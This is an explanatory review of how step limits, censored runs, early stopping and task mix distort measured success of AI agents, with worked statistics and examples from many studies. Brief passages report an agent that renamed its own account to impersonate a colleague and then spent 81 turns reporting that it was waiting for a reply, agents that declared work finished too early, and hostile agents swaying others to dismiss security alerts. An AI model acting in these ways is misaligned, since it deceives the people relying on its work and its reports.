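Dropping the stopped runs amounts to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which is 67% of the time for the slow agent. That is rarely plausible. Dropping them also rewards an agent for running aimlessly until the limit instead of submitting a wrong answer.

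The censored estimate depends on the chance that a stopped run would have succeeded. If that chance is the same for both agents, the slow agent leads only when the chance is above 17%. The evaluator can't estimate it from a Kaplan–Meier curve when every run has the same limit, because no run continues past that point, so the evaluator has to resume some of the stopped runs. Raghu and colleagues checked their own method this way, continuing runs many times from the same point.

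The paper's exact rule grades an estimate partly as if the run had succeeded and partly as if it had failed, weighted by the chance that the run would have succeeded if it hadn't been stopped. When nobody has measured that chance, a simplified rule sets it to zero, which counts the run as failed. According to the paper, this changes what the agent has to predict. If an agent would eventually succeed in 60% of runs but in only 30% before the limit, the simplified rule rewards it for saying 30%.

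A limit can stop a large share of runs without being too low. In the tests with simulated token limits, one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. A much higher limit hardly improved its success rate, so counting its stopped runs as failures was nearly accurate.

### Raising a limit from 30 steps to 60

The obvious test is to rerun the tasks with a higher limit, but the results can also change by chance. Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, had a handicapped agent search simulated rooms for objects such as an apple. The agent sees only two metres ahead, and a leader that sees the whole room guides it. Baek and colleagues first set a limit of 30 steps, then repeated 91 tasks with a limit of 60. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

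| Agent | 30 steps | 60 steps | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 26 (28.6%) | 31 (34.1%) | 5.5 points | 19.2% |
| Handicapped | 8 (8.8%) | 13 (14.3%) | 5.5 points | 62.5% |

With the extra steps, each agent solved five more tasks, so their success rates rose by the same number of percentage points. The handicapped agent's relative gain was far larger only because it started from a lower rate.

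The extra steps also did not produce most of the handicapped agent's gain. It solved seven tasks that it had failed before, but its total rose by only five, so it must have failed two that it had previously solved. Only one of the seven new successes took more than 30 steps, so the other six would have counted under the old limit.

Baek and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to chance variation between runs, which fits these numbers. They add that a longer limit gives the agent more opportunities to recover from a bad start. Those opportunities can't explain the success of six runs that didn't use the additional steps, unless knowing about the longer limit changed the agent's behavior.

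The choice of tasks may also have made an increase likely. The paper calls the 91 tasks failed, although both agents had solved some of them. "Failed" may mean that the leader and its partner did not both reach the object, which would fit the numbers. On the full set of 100 tasks, the leader succeeded 35 times and its partner 17 times, in each case nine more than on the 91, so the nine omitted tasks would be the ones both had solved. Leaving out joint successes lowers both agents' starting success rates, partly because it removes lucky runs, so a second attempt at the remaining tasks would tend to go better even with the same limit.

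A fairer test would rerun the tasks several times under each limit. Comparing the two sets of new runs would show the effect of the limit, and comparing the old and new 30-step runs would show the effect of trying again.

### When the agent decides when to stop

Many runs end before the limit because the agent considers itself finished. In *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment, for example how an alien organism inherits traits. Some models submitted their answers too early and others too late, so Luo and colleagues tested each model in a fixed setting, where it answered after 50 steps (25 in the genetics task), and a free setting, where it chose when to answer. Only interactions with the environment counted as steps, so agents could take notes or run calculations without using any.

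Letting models choose when to stop helped some and hurt others. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points on both the genetics task and a grid exploration task. Qwen3-235B lost 6.4 points on a task that involved transforming sequences of letters, and its average number of tool calls there fell from 99 to 25. Luo and colleagues think the model became overconfident or gave up too soon.

They also suggest that the fixed limit was too tight for Gemini, but their own counts of tool calls don't support this. In the free setting, Gemini made fewer calls on both tasks where it improved, and its average on the genetics task dropped from 69 to 33. Some of these calls were notes or calculations rather than steps, but Gemini doesn't seem to have needed longer experiments. It may have done better by answering before its record of the experiments became long and confusing, or the difference may be chance.

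A fixed number of steps gives every model the same opportunity to gather evidence. If models can choose when to stop, their scores also depend on whether they know when they have enough. That setting is closer to ordinary use, but a low score in it could mean either that a model reasons badly or that it only stops too soon.

PaperBench shows that how agents use a fixed time limit can change their ranking. With a 12-hour limit and freedom to stop early, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop early and prompted the agents to work in small pieces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.1% and o1 scored 24.4%. Because both the prompts and the option to stop changed, stopping early may explain only part of the reversal.

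Agents still stopped early in 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. In three runs that Hu and colleagues selected, agents said they had finished, but their scores rose by 7 to 25% after the software prompted them to continue. Such prompts need to be the same for every model. According to the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test of AI research skills, someone manually told GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early. This makes its score hard to compare with that of a model left to stop by itself.

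Agents can also stop too late. On the aircraft task in OWE-Bench, some kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one. Cole and colleagues grade the last submission, so this mistake lowers the score. Infrathon reports the best valid score from the whole run, so its results don't show the mistake.

### No failures so far

A short limit can make a system look safer, as well as weaker, than it is. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied groups of AI agents that review security alerts while a hostile minority argues for dismissing them. A group failed if its honest agents shifted lastingly towards dismissal. In one condition, where agents could read one another's reasons, none of the four groups failed within 20 rounds, but failures occurred when that condition was run for 60 rounds.

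The 20-round result was therefore not evidence that showing reasons prevents this kind of failure. Magistrali and Shani treat groups that haven't failed by the end as censored and conclude that visible reasons can delay failure. A separate comparison with eight groups per condition also found that failures happened later when reasons were visible.

The small number of groups and the short observation period limit what the shorter test could establish. Even if each group had a 50% chance of failing within 20 rounds, all four would get through about 6% of the time. Adding groups can't make up for the short observation period. If the pressure takes 25 rounds to have an effect, even a thousand groups would all look safe after 20. With a constant hazard of 2% per round, by contrast, about 67% of groups would survive 20 rounds but only 30% would survive 60. A test without failures supports a claim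 about the period it covered, and extending that claim to longer use requires evidence about how the hazard changes afterwards.

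## Success sorted by observed run length, in logs and in deployment

Anyone with a log of agent runs can group the runs by number of steps and calculate each group's success rate. This requires no human timings, specially built tasks or repeated runs, so it is the easiest analysis of length to carry out. It is also the easiest to misread, because the number of steps depends partly on how the run went.

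In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. Instead of looking for Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. This would appear in a log as a failed run of 98 actions, but the agent went wrong within the first 20 or so, and most of the run's length came afterwards.

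Errors also came early in the 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems that Wang and colleagues analysed. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible in the outcome was 67% of the run's length. A language model located these errors, so the positions are approximate. In the 88 runs where people had marked the decisive mistake, the model's location was within one step of theirs 59% of the time.

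### Why failed runs are longer

Some agents are built in a way that makes their failed runs longer. RepairAgent, a program that fixes bugs, keeps trying until it finds a fix or a rule stops it. Its failed runs averaged 40 rounds and its successful ones 22, according to *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025). In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), which covers three other coding agents on two benchmarks, failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones.

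This pattern can appear even if length has no effect on success. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving its task at each step, and a run ends when the agent solves the task or after 50 steps. The agent succeeds in 64% of runs. Every run that ends before step 50 succeeds, and 98% of the runs that reach step 50 fail. When the runs are sorted by length, the success rate appears to collapse at the end, although the agent was as likely to solve the task at step 50 as at step 1.

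Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, found a case in which run length alone separated the successes from the failures. He had 80 recordings of a simulated robot arm trying to move a bowl to a plate, and wanted to remove the defective ones before training another robot controller on the rest. The arm succeeded in 16 recordings, which ended after about 325 steps. In the other 64, it opened its gripper too early, dropped the bowl and carried on empty-handed until the 500-step limit.

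Bedi scored each measure of quality by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good recording above a randomly chosen defective one. Path length had an AUROC of 1.000, but when he cut every recording to 324 steps, it fell to 0.500, no better than chance. The gripper had opened before the cut in 91% of the defective recordings, so the defect was still detectable in those. A measure of when the gripper opened fell only from 0.957 to 0.804, while a measure of how smoothly the arm moved fell from 0.979 to 0.447, because it too had mostly been detecting length. Bedi tested only one task and one type of defect, but the same thing can happen in any log where runs stop at success but not at failure.

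### A better agent in both groups that does worse overall

Sorting by observed length can also reverse a comparison between two agents. Agents C and D, both hypothetical, each make 100 runs.

| Agent | Short runs | Long runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 85% of 20 | 40% of 80 | 49% |
| D | 80% of 80 | 30% of 20 | 70% |

C is better than D in both groups but 21 points worse overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 80% of C's runs are long, compared with 20% of D's.

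The fairer comparison depends on why C's runs are longer. If a company gave C most of its large projects and D most of its small jobs, C's assignments would lower its overall rate, and comparing the agents within each group would be fairer. With equal numbers of large and small jobs, C would score 62.5% and D 55%.

Now suppose that both agents attempted the same 100 tasks and C simply takes more steps. The next table shows one way the results could break down, with the same totals as before.

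| Tasks | C's successes | D's successes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy tasks, short for both | 17 (85%) | 19 (95%) |
| 60 medium tasks, long for C but short for D | 28 (47%) | 45 (75%) |
| 20 hard tasks, long for both | 4 (20%) | 6 (30%) |

D is better at every kind of task. C looks better in both length groups only because the medium tasks count as long for C and short for D, so they raise C's average on long runs and lower D's average on short ones. The overall rates are the fair comparison in this case.

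Logs of real use often combine the two problems, since people give agents different tasks and the agents also work at different speeds. Neither overall success rates nor success rates by run length then compare the agents fairly. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* reports that SWE-agent usually takes two to three times as many steps as OpenHands. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 runs, finds that even agents with nearly equal results can work in consistently different ways.

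In real data, whether failed runs are longer than successful ones can depend on what the analyst holds fixed. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs were longer when they compared each agent's own runs across tasks, but successful runs were longer when they compared different agents on the same task.

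The first comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, and hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. The second mixes weak and strong agents. Strong agents may take more steps because they read more of the code before editing it and test more afterwards, habits that Mehtiyev and Assunção found to be associated with success. Runs of nearly the same length can also end differently. On one bug, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and fixed it with a single edit, while GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

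### Two methods compared on their longest runs

*Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, from September 2026, compares two ways of running the same model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. ReAct is a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The Adaptive Consistency Graph (ACG) adds a memory that links the model's findings and presents the relevant ones before each decision. The model attempted the same 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite with each method, with a nominal limit of 100 actions per task. Among runs that took 61 to 100 actions, 50.0% succeeded with ACG and 34.7% with ReAct.

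The researchers grouped the runs afterward by the number of actions each took. ReAct's group contains 98 runs, and ACG's long runs may be on different tasks from ReAct's. If ACG took more than 60 actions on some medium tasks that ReAct finished sooner, those tasks would raise ACG's success rate on long runs, as such tasks do for agent C. The paper warns that the groups don't contain matched tasks and that the results don't show whether a different action limit would improve success.

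The order reverses on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that agents answer by searching a fixed collection of documents. ReAct succeeded in 14.1% of its long runs and ACG in 6.9%. ReAct also led in runs of up to 20 actions (97.2% to 88.7%) and over all questions (68.2% to 62.7%). A third method, ACON, which compresses the agent's history, had high success rates in several of the shorter length groups but answered only 48.4% of all questions. Its failures were concentrated at other lengths, so its success rates in those groups overstate its overall performance.

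For SWE-bench Lite, the paper also sorts tasks by the number of separate places in the code that the reference fix changes. ACG led 71.6% to 65.3% on fixes in one place and 48.6% to 37.8% on fixes in three places. These results are better evidence than the 15-point lead on long runs that ACG helps on harder tasks, because the number of places is known before the run and is the same for both methods. But few tasks have three-place fixes, so the increase in ACG's lead from about 6 points to 11 could be chance.

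### Errors that follow errors

If long runs fail because each mistake makes the next one more likely, errors should cluster in logs, and they do. Wang and colleagues cite data on SWE-agent running GPT-4, whose code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They caution that errors don't occur at random, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the drop.

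Differences in difficulty alone could produce a gap of about this size, even if a failure had no effect on the next attempt. Suppose an agent makes 84% of its attempts on simple code, where 98% succeed, and 16% on difficult code, where half succeed. Overall, about 90% of attempts succeed. But after a failure, another attempt in the same place succeeds only about 58% of the time, because most failures happen in difficult code.

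Comparing repeated runs by the same model on the same task rules out much of this explanation. Wang and colleagues cite a study of such runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. After a tool call that departed from the usual route through the task, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so too. They think this natural experiment supports a causal claim. But a run can get into a difficult situation by chance, which then makes several calls in a row go wrong. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is stronger evidence because they put the errors into the history themselves.

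### Weak early warnings within a task

Because failed runs tend to be long, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* suggests that monitoring runs or stopping them early could save computation. This would work only if a monitor could tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task. Published monitors seem to do well, often with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94, but those scores usually come from runs of many different tasks.

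Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the problem with two bugs in Django, a web framework. In ten attempts at each, an agent fixed the first bug nine times and the second bug once. A predictor that never looked at a run, but gave every attempt at the first bug a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, would have an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs. Its AUROC for either bug alone would be exactly 0.500, because all ten attempts get the same score.

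The same thing happens in the large collections of repeated runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed. More than 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to compute the overall AUROC differed in task or model. A predictor given only each task's difficulty for each model reached an overall AUROC of 0.945. Among runs of the same task by the same model, monitors given the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Predictions improved later in the run and were better for weaker agents.

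They also replayed the runs under fixed token budgets. Stopping runs early helped only when the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, far above what the early monitors achieved. Using task difficulty to allocate tokens worked better than only aborting runs. A rule such as "stop after 60 steps" may likewise identify hard tasks more than bad attempts, in which case restarting the agent would give it the same hard task.

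### Success by human time in everyday use

In logs of real use, people choose the tasks and often correct the model as it works. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published analysis of such logs. It covers a sample from one week in November 2025, with one million conversations from Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, and one million records from its programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The report sorts results by estimated human time, not by the length of the conversation.

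| | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Human time at which success falls to 50% | About 19 hours, extrapolated | 3.5 hours |

API success fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. In chat it fell much more slowly. The task length at which success falls to 50% is more than five times as long in chat as in the API, but this doesn't mean Claude itself is more capable in chat.

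Appel and colleagues suggest that people in a chat in effect split a long task into smaller steps and correct Claude along the way. If Claude does each of eight steps correctly 90% of the time and nobody intervenes, it completes the whole task 43% of the time. If the user notices every mistake and Claude gets one more try at that step, it completes the task 92% of the time, but that figure measures Claude and the user together.

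The API data can't show such corrections, because each record is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. A job that takes 20 requests can appear as 20 separate records, and a response that leaves the work half done may look like a failure even if the next one finishes it.

Users also decide which tasks to bring. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the observed success rate will be higher than it would be on all the tasks they might have tried. Companies using the API pick work that is easy to automate, while people who chat pick work that benefits from going back and forth. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might not improve the curve, because people may respond by giving it harder versions of the same tasks.

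Claude judged from the transcripts whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. Appel and colleagues compared its judgements with human ratings on small sets of examples. They aimed mainly to get the direction of differences right, and they warn against treating any of the measures as exact. A transcript often won't show whether the code later broke or the client rejected the document. If such hidden faults are more common in long tasks, true success falls faster than the curves show. The time estimates may also depend on how the conversation went, since a simple request that led to many complications can look like a big task afterwards.

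Each point on the chart is a type of task from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, rather than an individual request. One type, such as correcting errors in software, can include both a five-minute fix and a week's work. The chart therefore shows that success rates are lower for types of task that take people longer on average, but not that success falls as a particular job gets longer.

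The averages suggest that this grouping matters. A straight line fitted to all the API records would pass through their average, 49% success at 1.7 hours, so a falling line would cross 50% before 1.7 hours, not at 3.5 hours. The chart probably gives rare types of task as much weight as common ones, and the common ones seem to succeed less often than other tasks of the same length. Software development, for instance, had a success rate of 61% in chat, below the chat average of 67%.

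Appel and colleagues compare the 3.5 hours with METR's 50% horizons of about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the data were collected. The figures are of similar magnitude, but METR assigns a fixed set of tasks and scores them separately, so the similarity only weakly supports either estimate.

The next edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March using February data, shows how quickly the mix of users and tasks can change. Anthropic found that coding continued to move from chat to the API, and that more experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and got successful responses more often. The trade publication PPC Land reports that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% between the two editions. Personal tasks tend to go well, with a success rate of 78% for everyday life management in the November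 data. If seven in every hundred conversations changed from software development to such tasks, average success would rise by about 1.2 percentage points with no change in the model. This effect is small, but the mix could change much more at a particular task length.

### Fairer comparisons and what they require

The most direct remedy is to have every agent attempt the same tasks, preferably several times each, so that the analyst can hold both the task and the agent fixed. This is easy in a benchmark. A company usually can't have two agents do every job, but it can assign incoming jobs to them at random, so that each gets a similar mix on average. It would need about 400 jobs per agent in each length class to have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%.

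Where random assignment isn't possible, an analyst can sort the jobs by a length fixed in advance, such as human time or the size of a reference solution. The length has to be estimated without seeing how the run went. In Anthropic's data, this would mean estimating human time from the user's first message alone instead of the whole transcript. Tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty, so an agent that gets the harder two-hour jobs will still look worse than it is.

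To guide decisions during a run, an analyst can take all runs still active at a fixed step and calculate the share that eventually succeed. Medical statisticians call this landmarking. It requires step-by-step records, and any prediction may use only what had happened by that step. For the agent with a 2% chance of solving its task at each step, 60% of runs are still active after step 25, and 40% of those go on to succeed. A supervisor can use that 40% figure during a run, when its final length is still unknown.

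Landmarking still doesn't make two agents comparable. By step 25, a fast agent may have finished all its easy tasks, so its remaining runs are on harder tasks than a slow agent's remaining runs. To find out which agent would do better from that point, an evaluator would have to start both from the same saved state.
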